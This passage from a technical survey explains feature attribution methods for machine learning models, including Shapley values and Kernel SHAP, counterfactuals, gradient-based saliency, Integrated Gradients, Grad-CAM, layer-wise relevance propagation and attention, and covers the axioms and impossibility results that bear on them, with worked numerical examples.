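where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. With ten features, a version with one feature present has a weight of 0.1, as does a version with nine, while a version with five has about 0.0014. These extremes are informative because they show what a feature does almost alone and what it adds to almost everything else. LIME's weights, in contrast, decrease steadily as more features disappear.

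The formula gives infinite weight to the versions with all features and with none, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. In the loan example, the two scores must therefore add up to 0.6. The versions with only a job and only savings have equal weight, so the best fit has the same error on both. Scores of 0.4 for the job and 0.2 for savings achieve this, because the surrogate then gives 0.6 and 0.4 for these versions, each 0.1 above the model's output.

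The regression gives exact Shapley values when it includes every possible version of the input, and estimates when it uses a random sample of them. These estimates can vary between runs, as LIME's do. In tests on decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer model evaluations to reach similar accuracy than averaging over random feature orders did.

Tree models allow an exact and much faster calculation, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee published in 2018 as Tree SHAP. Every input that reaches the same end point, or leaf, of a decision tree gets the same output, and only the few features tested on the path to that leaf affect whether an input reaches it. The algorithm can therefore keep a running count of the relevant sets as it moves down the tree, without evaluating the model separately for each set. Its running time grows with the number of leaves times the square of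 the tree's depth. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a depth of 10, that is roughly 100,000 steps, however many features the data has. In a forest or another sum of trees, the Shapley values of the separate trees add up.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

The formula requires the model's output when some features are absent, but most models need a value for every input. The value function is the rule that supplies this output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes it as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation and distinguishes three common versions.

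The simplest version replaces the values of absent features with their values in a fixed baseline input, so the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is someone who has savings but no job, the loan applicant's job gets a score of 0.5 and their savings get 0, because both people have savings.

The marginal version replaces absent features with values from randomly chosen people and averages the outputs. It ignores any relationship between the absent and present features. The conditional version averages only over people who share the applicant's values for the features that are present.

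The marginal and conditional versions agree when features are independent, but correlation makes them disagree. Suppose a model approves every applicant with a high income and ignores the district where they live. Half of all applicants have a high income and live in the northern district, and the rest have a lower income and live in the southern district. The model's average output is 0.5, and its output for a high-income northern applicant is 1.

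Suppose we know only that the applicant lives in the north. The marginal version draws incomes from all applicants, so the expected output stays at 0.5. It therefore gives the district a score of 0 and income a score of 0.5. The conditional version draws incomes only from northerners, who all have high incomes, so knowing the district raises the expected output to 1. Whichever feature comes first now gets the whole 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 0.25, although the model never uses the district.

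*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the question. A refused applicant wants to know what the model responds to, and the researchers found that marginal values were better at identifying changes that would alter the prediction. A biologist may instead use a model to find out which genes are related to a disease. When the model used only one of several correlated genes, conditional values recovered more of the genes that mattered.

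Giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use can also help an auditor. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, in which lenders disadvantage a group indirectly by using a feature such as location. A conditional score can be large even for a feature the model never receives, if its other inputs reveal that feature.

Both versions have practical problems. The marginal version tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as a high income in the southern district, where its outputs may be arbitrary. The conditional version requires an estimate of how all the features are related. If nobody else in the data has the applicant's exact age and income, averaging over matching people returns the applicant's own result. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that conditional values are highly sensitive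 to such gaps in the data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models pretrained on many tables to make the estimates that the conditional version requires.

People use the name "SHAP" for both the conditional and marginal versions. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages but approximated them by assuming the features were independent, which gives the marginal version. Tree SHAP also has variants, so its "exact" values are exact only for the chosen value function.

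### Large models

These calculations take a lot of compute for large models, because each one requires running the model many times and a prompt can have thousands of parts. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measures how 100 adjectives in prompts affect language models. An exact calculation would require testing 2¹⁰⁰ sets of adjectives, more than 10³⁰, so the paper approximates the result with Kernel SHAP.

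Researchers can also train a second model to predict the Shapley values directly. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does this for text classifiers, so a new explanation requires no further calls to the classifier. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies Shapley values to models that answer questions about pictures. It treats pieces of the question and picture as players, which makes it possible to check how much of an answer came from the wording alone. The paper also describes FastSHAP, an existing method for predicting Shapley values, which shifts the predicted scores so that they add up to the correct total, although individual scores can still be wrong.

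Language models often choose their words partly at random, so when the output changes after words are removed from a prompt, the change may be due to chance instead of the removal. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the usual guarantees for Shapley values assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. They found that whether the guarantees hold for a language model depends on how the software computes the values, and that faster computation can reduce accuracy or break these guarantees.

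### Rules and counterfactuals

A feature's score does not show what would happen if that feature changed. In the sickness example, fever has a Shapley value of 1, yet removing the fever from a patient with both symptoms would raise the model's output from 2 to 5. Rules and counterfactual explanations state directly how such changes affect the prediction.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed a rule called an anchor in *Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2018). It is a set of conditions under which the prediction almost always stays the same, even when other features change. An anchor's precision is how often altered inputs that meet the conditions get the same prediction, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet them. The algorithm starts with no conditions and adds them one at a time. It estimates the precision of the best candidates by sampling, and looks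 for the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach a chosen precision, such as 95%.

Suppose the lender in the earlier example approves everyone with a score above 0.4. "Has a job" is then an anchor with a precision of 100%, because applicants with a job score 0.5 or 0.8. Savings have a Shapley value of 0.2 but don't affect the approval. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.6, the Shapley values stay the same, but a job is no longer enough and the anchor becomes "has a job and savings". An anchor specifies which inputs its explanation applies to, which neither LIME nor SHAP does. Its precision still depends on how the algorithm generates altered inputs, so correlated features cause the same difficulty as in the marginal version of Shapley values.

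A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different outcome, such as "had your income been higher, the loan would have been granted". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output, d measures the distance from the original input x, and λ sets how strongly the search favours reaching the desired output over staying close to x. With a threshold of 0.4, an applicant with savings but no job scores 0.3 and gets a refusal. The counterfactual is "had you had a job, the loan would have been granted", since the result would have been 0.8.

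Unlike an anchor, which gives conditions that are enough to keep a prediction, a counterfactual gives a change to the input that would reverse it. Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input. However, a counterfactual does not show that the feature it changes was the main reason for the decision, because many other changes might also have reversed it. For example, a refused applicant might have succeeded with either a higher income or less debt, and which change counts as smaller depends on how distance is measured.

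Even a correct counterfactual describes only the model. Someone who takes a better-paid job may also move house or have spent less time with their employer, and those changes could lead to another refusal. For images, the closest input that changes the prediction may be an adversarial image that looks the same as the original, so the counterfactual is correct but gives a person no usable reason for the prediction.

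## Explaining one prediction with gradients and backpropagated relevance

Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP run a model on many altered inputs and compare the outputs. Researchers with access to a network's internals can instead calculate how its output would respond to a small change in any input feature.

### The gradient of a class score

The gradient of a class score gives, for each input feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the rate for a pixel is 3, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. The small classifier in the PyTorch tutorial takes 3,072 numbers as input, so estimating its gradient by changing them one at a time would take 3,073 runs. Backpropagation starts at the class score and works back through the layers, computing all 3,072 rates in a single pass. Training uses the same algorithm to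 compute how the loss depends on each weight.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman turned the gradient into a saliency map by assigning each pixel the largest of its absolute gradients for red, green and blue. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most.

The gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from a feature's contribution even in a linear model. Suppose a score is 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ and an applicant has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10. The gradient is 2 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, but x₁ adds only 2 to the score while x₂ adds 5. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value, a method called gradient × input, gives the correct contributions here.

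Neither method works when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for any higher x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient × input, although raising x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. This is called saturation, and it also happens in large networks. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, gradually brightened a photograph from black to normal brightness and recorded the score that Inception-V4, an ImageNet classifier, gave the correct class. The score rose early on and then hardly changed, so we can learn little about what raised the score from the gradient at normal brightness.

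### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along the way from a baseline input to the actual input, so it includes the stretch where the output was still rising. The path is a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and its points are x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. A short step along this line changes the output by the sum, over all features, of each feature's gradient times the distance that feature moved. Adding up all the steps gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′). Integrated Gradients keeps a separate total for each feature:

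IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ] dα

In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

Software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradient is 1 at two of them, so the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, and using more points if they do not.

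Integrated Gradients sometimes agrees with Shapley values. In the loan example from the previous section, if a job and savings can each vary smoothly from 0 to 1, it also gives 0.4 to the job and 0.2 to the savings. The methods disagree on the function min(x₁, x₂) when the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Between these points, x₁ is always the smaller number on the straight line, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues thought that preferring one result over the other was somewhat subjective.

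They also used the method to find faults. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours, because a flaw in the network's design prevented it from fully combining information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In a model that predicts what kind of answer a question needs, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question, which looks like a spurious cue.

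A different path gives the same total but can divide it differently among the pixels. A straight path changes all pixels in proportion, whereas *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) changes the least important pixels first. On a photograph of a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot.

### How the baseline changes the result

Each score depends on the baseline as well as the input. In the saturation example with x = 2, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, a baseline of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives a score of 0 because the output has already reached its maximum there.

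For images, the usual baseline is black. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no credit even if the network relies on them. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with a photograph of a killer whale, in which the black parts of the animal receive no importance. A white baseline would cause the same problem for the white parts. In medical data, zero can be a dangerous value. With a baseline of 0, a blood sugar level of 0 would get a score of 0, although it would be fatal.

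Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a class score near zero and contains no signal. The second condition matters because an adversarial image can also score near zero, and using it as the baseline would let its hidden pattern affect the explanation. For text, they replace each word's numerical representation with a list of zeros, although no real word is represented that way.

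Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternative baselines for images. A blurred copy of the photograph is not blind to one particular colour, but it favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change when blurred. Random noise can match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many baselines reduces that problem. When those baselines are real training images, the method is called expected gradients, and its scores explain how the prediction differs from the model's typical output. Sturmfels and colleagues reach no conclusion about which baseline is best.

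### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs often look speckled, because the gradient can change sharply between almost identical images. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov and colleagues, 2017) reduces this by adding random noise to the image n times and averaging the gradient maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(x + ε)

Here ∇f is the gradient and ε is a new sample of noise for each copy. If the noise in the saturation example has a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the noisy copies of x = 2 fall below 1, where the gradient is 1. SmoothGrad therefore gives about 0.16 instead of 0. With a standard deviation of 0.25, almost no copies fall below 1, so the result is close to 0.

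As Sarpong and Commey explain, the average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. It describes the model's behaviour around the image rather than at it, so a smoother map isn't necessarily more faithful. If the software averages absolute values, the map is no longer the gradient of any blurred model. Noise can also push pixels outside the valid range, for example by making a black pixel darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle to these out-of-range values.

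### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation produces sharper maps by changing how the backward pass treats ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass. An earlier method, the deconvnet, ignores that input and lets through only positive signals. Springenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, require both conditions:

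| Input to the ReLU | Signal from the layer above | Ordinary backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals that would reduce the score, so its result is not a true gradient. Its maps show crisp outlines of objects, but they can be almost the same for different classes. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) computed them for a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the map for "tiger cat" looked very similar to the map for "boxer". Such a map can't show why the network chose one class over the other. Researchers later found that the maps also change little when they randomize the network's weights.

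### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with the channels of a late convolutional layer instead of single pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last such layer because its channels respond to large structures, such as parts of objects, but still record where they are. The method first gives each channel k a weight for the class c, which is the average gradient of the class score over all Z positions in the channel's map:

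αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y_c ÷ ∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y_c is the class score and Aₖ(i, j) is the channel's activation at position (i, j). The saliency at each position is then

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

Suppose that for the class "ship", a channel that responds to hulls has a weight of 0.5 and one that responds to wheels has a weight of −0.4. Where their activations are 4 and 1, the saliency is 0.5 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Where they are 1 and 5, the weighted sum is −1.5, so the saliency is set to 0. Without this cut-off at zero, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class.

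In the VGG network, the map has only 14 × 14 positions, which the software enlarges to the size of the photograph. The map can show that the cat matters, but it is too coarse to show whether the cat's stripes do. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore also multiply the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. Its fine detail still comes from guided backpropagation, which on its own hardly distinguishes between classes.

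The Grad-CAM paper tested the method by drawing a box around the brightest region of each map and comparing it with the object's true location. With VGG-16, the error rate for the top prediction was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes based on gradient maps. Both figures include the 30.4% of images that the network misclassified. Maps score well on this test when they highlight the object, so a map that correctly showed the horse classifier relying on a copyright tag would score badly.

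Averaging the gradient can also hide a channel's influence. If a channel's gradient is 1 at half the positions and −1 at the other half, its weight is zero and the channel disappears from the map, even though the score depends on it at every position. HiResCAM, a later variant that Sarpong and Commey describe, multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

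Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below it, until it reaches the input. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for neural networks and some older classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to find that the horse classifier relied on a copyright tag.

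The basic rule gives each input a share in proportion to what it added to the unit's activation. If unit i has activation zᵢ and its connection to unit j has weight wᵢⱼ, then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢwᵢⱼ ÷ (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))] × Rⱼ

where R is relevance, zⱼ is the total that unit j received, and ε is a small constant. If two inputs added 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they get 6 and 2. A ReLU passes its relevance down unchanged.

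The constant ε matters when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, the total is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 is split into 30 and −29. Setting ε to 0.1 halves these to 15 and −14.5, but they then sum to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost.

The relevance of the input features adds up to the class score, apart from this loss and whatever the constants in each layer absorb. But the basic rule doesn't solve the saturation problem. At x = 2 the ReLU in the example outputs 0, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and x receives none. For image classifiers, researchers usually combine several rules, such as one that gives extra weight to positive contributions in some layers.

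### Access and cost

All six methods need more than the model's answers, so someone who can only query a commercial model can't use them. They differ in what they need from the network:

| Method | Access | Computation for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradients at the input | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at the input | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
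| SmoothGrad | Gradients at the input | One gradient calculation per noisy copy |
| Guided backpropagation | A changed backward pass at every ReLU | One forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients at a convolutional layer | One forward pass and part of a backward pass |
| LRP | Weights and activations, with a rule for each type of layer | One forward and one backward pass |

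Occlusion with 196 positions would take 197 forward passes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that, on the photograph of the cat and dog, Grad-CAM produced a map very similar to the one from occlusion with a small fraction of the computation. Gradient-based methods do not work on ordinary decision trees, whose outputs change only in jumps.

### Attention weights as explanations

A transformer's attention weights seem to provide a built-in feature attribution. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens it can use. These weights add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, which are lists of numbers carrying the information to be passed on. A high weight on "terrible" in a negative film review looks like an explanation, and reading it requires no further calculation.

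In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued against reading the weights this way. They studied recurrent networks with an attention layer and found that the weights often correlated poorly with gradients, and that very different weights could give practically the same prediction. This can happen if, for example, two words have identical value vectors, because weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Even a high weight adds nothing to the output if the word's value vector is zero.

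Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each input without showing that a trained model would produce them. They proposed tests that take the whole model into account.

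Ablation evidence supports a narrower criticism. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), studies from 2019 found that the heads with the highest average attention weights weren't necessarily the most important for a task. Heads that attended strongly to neighbouring tokens were among the least important. Heads for rare words had lower average weights but were essential for unusual inputs.

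The remaining dispute is mostly about what purpose attention weights should serve. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) defends them as one part of an explanation that aims to reflect the model's architecture. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* argues that inspecting weights without intervening cannot establish what causes the output. These positions are compatible, because the weights accurately describe one step of the calculation but not how much that step affected the answer.

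### Tracing relevance through a transformer

Attention rollout combines the attention weights from all layers by multiplying them along each route. If a token in layer 2 gives a weight of 0.6 to a position that gave a weight of 0.5 to the word "not" in layer 1, that route contributes 0.3 to the score for "not". A common version also accounts for the part of each token's representation that skips the attention step. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that rollout still ignores the value vectors and the blocks of neurons. Rollout also usually gives the same scores whichever output someone wants to explain.

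LRP can include those parts, but it needs a rule for dividing relevance between the attention weights and the values they multiply. One version treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP, from 2024, assigns half to the weights and half to the values, then traces the weights' half back through the softmax that produced them.

Arras, Puri and colleagues compared the two in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), using about 29,000 examples in which a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They explained the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two tokens that the explanation scored highest. They also tested ALTI-Logit, which treats attention weights as constants and doesn't trace relevance back through blocks of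 neurons.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

Arras and colleagues could not explain why the best method differed between model families. The test also assumes that a model relies on the subject whenever it picks the correct verb, although another noun with the same grammatical number could sometimes have led it to the right answer.

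You et al. used a different standard, leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to one token at a time. On two sets of film reviews, LRP with constant attention weights agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, mainly because of the middle and later layers. They also found that AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order of a calculation. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, splitting relevance equally at each multiplication gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). Setting any of the three to zero lowers the output by 24 in both cases. Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard, though, because, like other forms of occlusion, it handles redundant words poorly.

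Researchers use LRP inside other methods despite these open questions. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score the tokens of models that process images and text, to reduce false statements. *CRANE* (2026) scores individual neurons in multilingual models to find those that matter for a particular language. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the record of basic operations that programming libraries already keep for calculating gradients, so that researchers don't have to write new code for every architecture.

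## What can be proved about explanations

Attribution methods often give different scores for the same prediction, and there is usually no correct list of scores to compare them with. Researchers have therefore proposed axioms, which are conditions that a good set of scores should meet, and proved which methods meet them. These proofs hold for every model that satisfies their assumptions, regardless of the dataset.

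### Five axioms

In the table, φᵢ is the score of feature i, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output | Σφᵢ = f(x) − f(x′) |
| Dummy | A feature that never changes the output scores zero | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0 |
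| Symmetry | Interchangeable features get equal scores | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i or j, then φᵢ = φⱼ |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores | φᵢ(αf + βg) = αφᵢ(f) + βφᵢ(g) |
| Implementation invariance | Models that always give the same output get the same scores | If f(x) = g(x) for every x, then φ(f) = φ(g) |

Shapley proved in 1953 that, once v is fixed, only one set of scores satisfies the first four axioms. A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a fire alarm has two smoke sensors, a and b, and sounds if at least one of them detects smoke:

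f = a + b − ab

The output is 1 when both sensors are at 1, and 0 at the baseline, where both are at 0. The function is a + b − ab. In the term a, sensor b is a dummy and scores 0, so by completeness sensor a scores 1. Likewise, sensor b scores 1 in the term b. The term −ab contributes −1 and the two sensors are interchangeable in it, so by symmetry and completeness each scores −0.5. By linearity, each sensor's total score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Any function of on/off features is a weighted sum of products like these, so the same steps determine all of its scores.

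Integrated Gradients is one of several path methods, which differ in their route from the baseline to the input. For smooth models, any fixed path satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, but it may break symmetry. For example, if the path for the alarm raises sensor a from 0 to 1 before raising b, a gets a score of 1 and b gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry. Sarpong and Commey report that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn added three more sets of axioms in 2025 that single out Integrated Gradients.

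The two uniqueness results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Shapley's assumes that the scores depend only on outputs with each feature either fully present or fully absent, while the result for Integrated Gradients assumes that they come from one continuous path. Shapley values with a fixed baseline also satisfy all five axioms, so the axioms alone aren't enough to choose between the two methods. They do rule out some other methods, such as AttnLRP, which breaks implementation invariance because its scores can depend on the order in which a network multiplies the same numbers.

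### Several methods on one function

The alarm is a useful test because the methods disagree about it and the correct calculation is never in doubt. These are the scores when both sensors detect smoke:

| Method | a | b | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | How fast does the output change if one sensor's value changes slightly? |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | How far does the output fall without this sensor? |
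| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does this sensor add, averaged over both orders? |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does this sensor add as both rise together from 0? |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | Which linear model best fits all four on/off combinations? |
| LIME, shrinking neighborhood | → 0 | → 0 | Which linear model best fits the input and its closest variants? |

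The gradient for a is 1 − b, which is 0 when b is 1. Along the straight path from the baseline, the gradient falls steadily from 1 to 0, so Integrated Gradients gives 0.5. For LIME, if each removed feature multiplies a version's weight by r, both scores are r ÷ (1 + r). This equals 0.5 when r is 1 and approaches 0 as r approaches 0.

All of these scores are correct because they measure different things. Occlusion shows that the alarm would still sound if one sensor broke, while Shapley values divide the credit for the alarm between the two sensors.

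### Five hidden choices

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between methods to five choices that users rarely see. The alarm's scores change with each of them:

| Choice | Question | Example | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | Shapley values, with absent sensors averaged over four equally common combinations | 0.125 | 0.125 |
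| Reference | Compared with what? | Integrated Gradients, starting from a = 1 and b = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path | By what route from the reference? | Gradients added up while raising a first, then b | 1 | 0 |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME with r = 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Conservation rule | What does the method pass back through the network? | LRP, treating b as a constant in the product ab | 0 | 1 |

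Integrated Gradients gives two scores of zero here because the alarm is already sounding when a is 1, so the output does not rise and there is no increase to divide. A list of scores is therefore hard to interpret without a statement of the choices used to produce it.

### An impossibility theorem

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients also give 0.5 and 0.5 for a different alarm, whose output is the average (a + b)/2, so we can't tell from these scores which alarm we have. Losing one sensor lowers the output by 0.5 in the averaging alarm but doesn't change it in the original.

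Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is very general. They consider someone who sees only the scores for one input and must decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves when a feature changes by up to δ. For example, the output might rise or fall as an applicant's income increases. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "falls" when the output falls, and specificity is the probability of answering "rises" when it rises. Both refer to the model on which the person's decision rule does worst. For any method that is complete and linear, and any rule based on its scores,

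specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, so it already reaches this limit.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range the question is about. The second is that the possible models include functions that behave in either of the two ways inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. The linearity requirement is weaker than the axiom above because it applies only to models that add up separate functions of each feature. In such a model, each feature's score must be the score it would get from its own function.

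The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. Suppose a model has a single feature with a value of 1, the baseline is 0, and we want to know how the model behaves between 0.9 and 1.1. Model A outputs x everywhere. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls as 2 − x. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness, both scores must be 1. But raising the feature slightly from 1 would raise A's output and lower B's.

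More generally, adjusting the model's behaviour at the baseline can produce any score without changing its behaviour near the input. For models with several features, Bilodeau and colleagues add one-feature functions like these, and linearity keeps their scores separate. A decision rule that uses only the scores must return "falls" with the same probability for both models. If that probability is h, the rule's sensitivity is at most h and its specificity at most 1 − h.

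This is a worst-case result. Scores alone can't guarantee a better answer than guessing, but they can still be informative. If we know that the model is linear, for instance, they determine its behaviour exactly. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP, but not gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for conditional SHAP, but it would need a different proof. They also proved that the gradient can reliably detect whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature.

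The theorem assumes that an attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients do, and shows that meeting these conditions isn't enough to answer certain questions about the model. Sarpong and Commey overstate this result when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar account.

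Such failures also occur outside specially constructed models. Bilodeau and colleagues considered simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, and for a certain range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score gave the wrong direction for between 25% and 50% of these functions.

They then trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether explanation methods could show if raising a feature would raise the output and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image test treated single pixels as features, so its results may have little bearing on maps that people use to find larger regions.

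A more direct approach is to run the model on changed inputs. Suppose we want to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, and we know that the output never changes by more than the input does. Bilodeau and colleagues derived a formula which implies that five random tests would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% would require about 20,000 runs.

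Another option is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that grouped attributions can model some very simple functions with one group of correlated features that ordinary attributions cannot. In the fire alarm example, scores of 1 for a, 1 for b and −1 for the pair reproduce all four outputs, but separate scores for a and b alone cannot.

### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

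Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, object to Shapley values on different grounds. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

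Their example is a decision tree with four on/off features. It outputs 1 only if feature 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on. When all four are off, the output is 0. Keeping features 2, 3 and 4 off guarantees this output, so feature 1 is irrelevant to the prediction. Turning on any one of the other three would change the output to 1. Yet with all 16 inputs equally likely, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.1719 and each of the others has −0.1198, so the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score.

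This is because Shapley values measure changes in the average output. The average output is 3/16 across all 16 inputs and 3/8 across the eight with feature 1 off. Having feature 1 off therefore raises the average, although changing feature 1 alone wouldn't change the prediction for this input.

Marques-Silva and Huang ranked features by Shapley value for all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on/off features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranked above all others for at least one input, which happened in 1,664 of about 1.05 million combinations of function and input. These percentages weight every possible function equally, so they don't measure how often the problem occurs in trained models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings can arise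 with any number of features.

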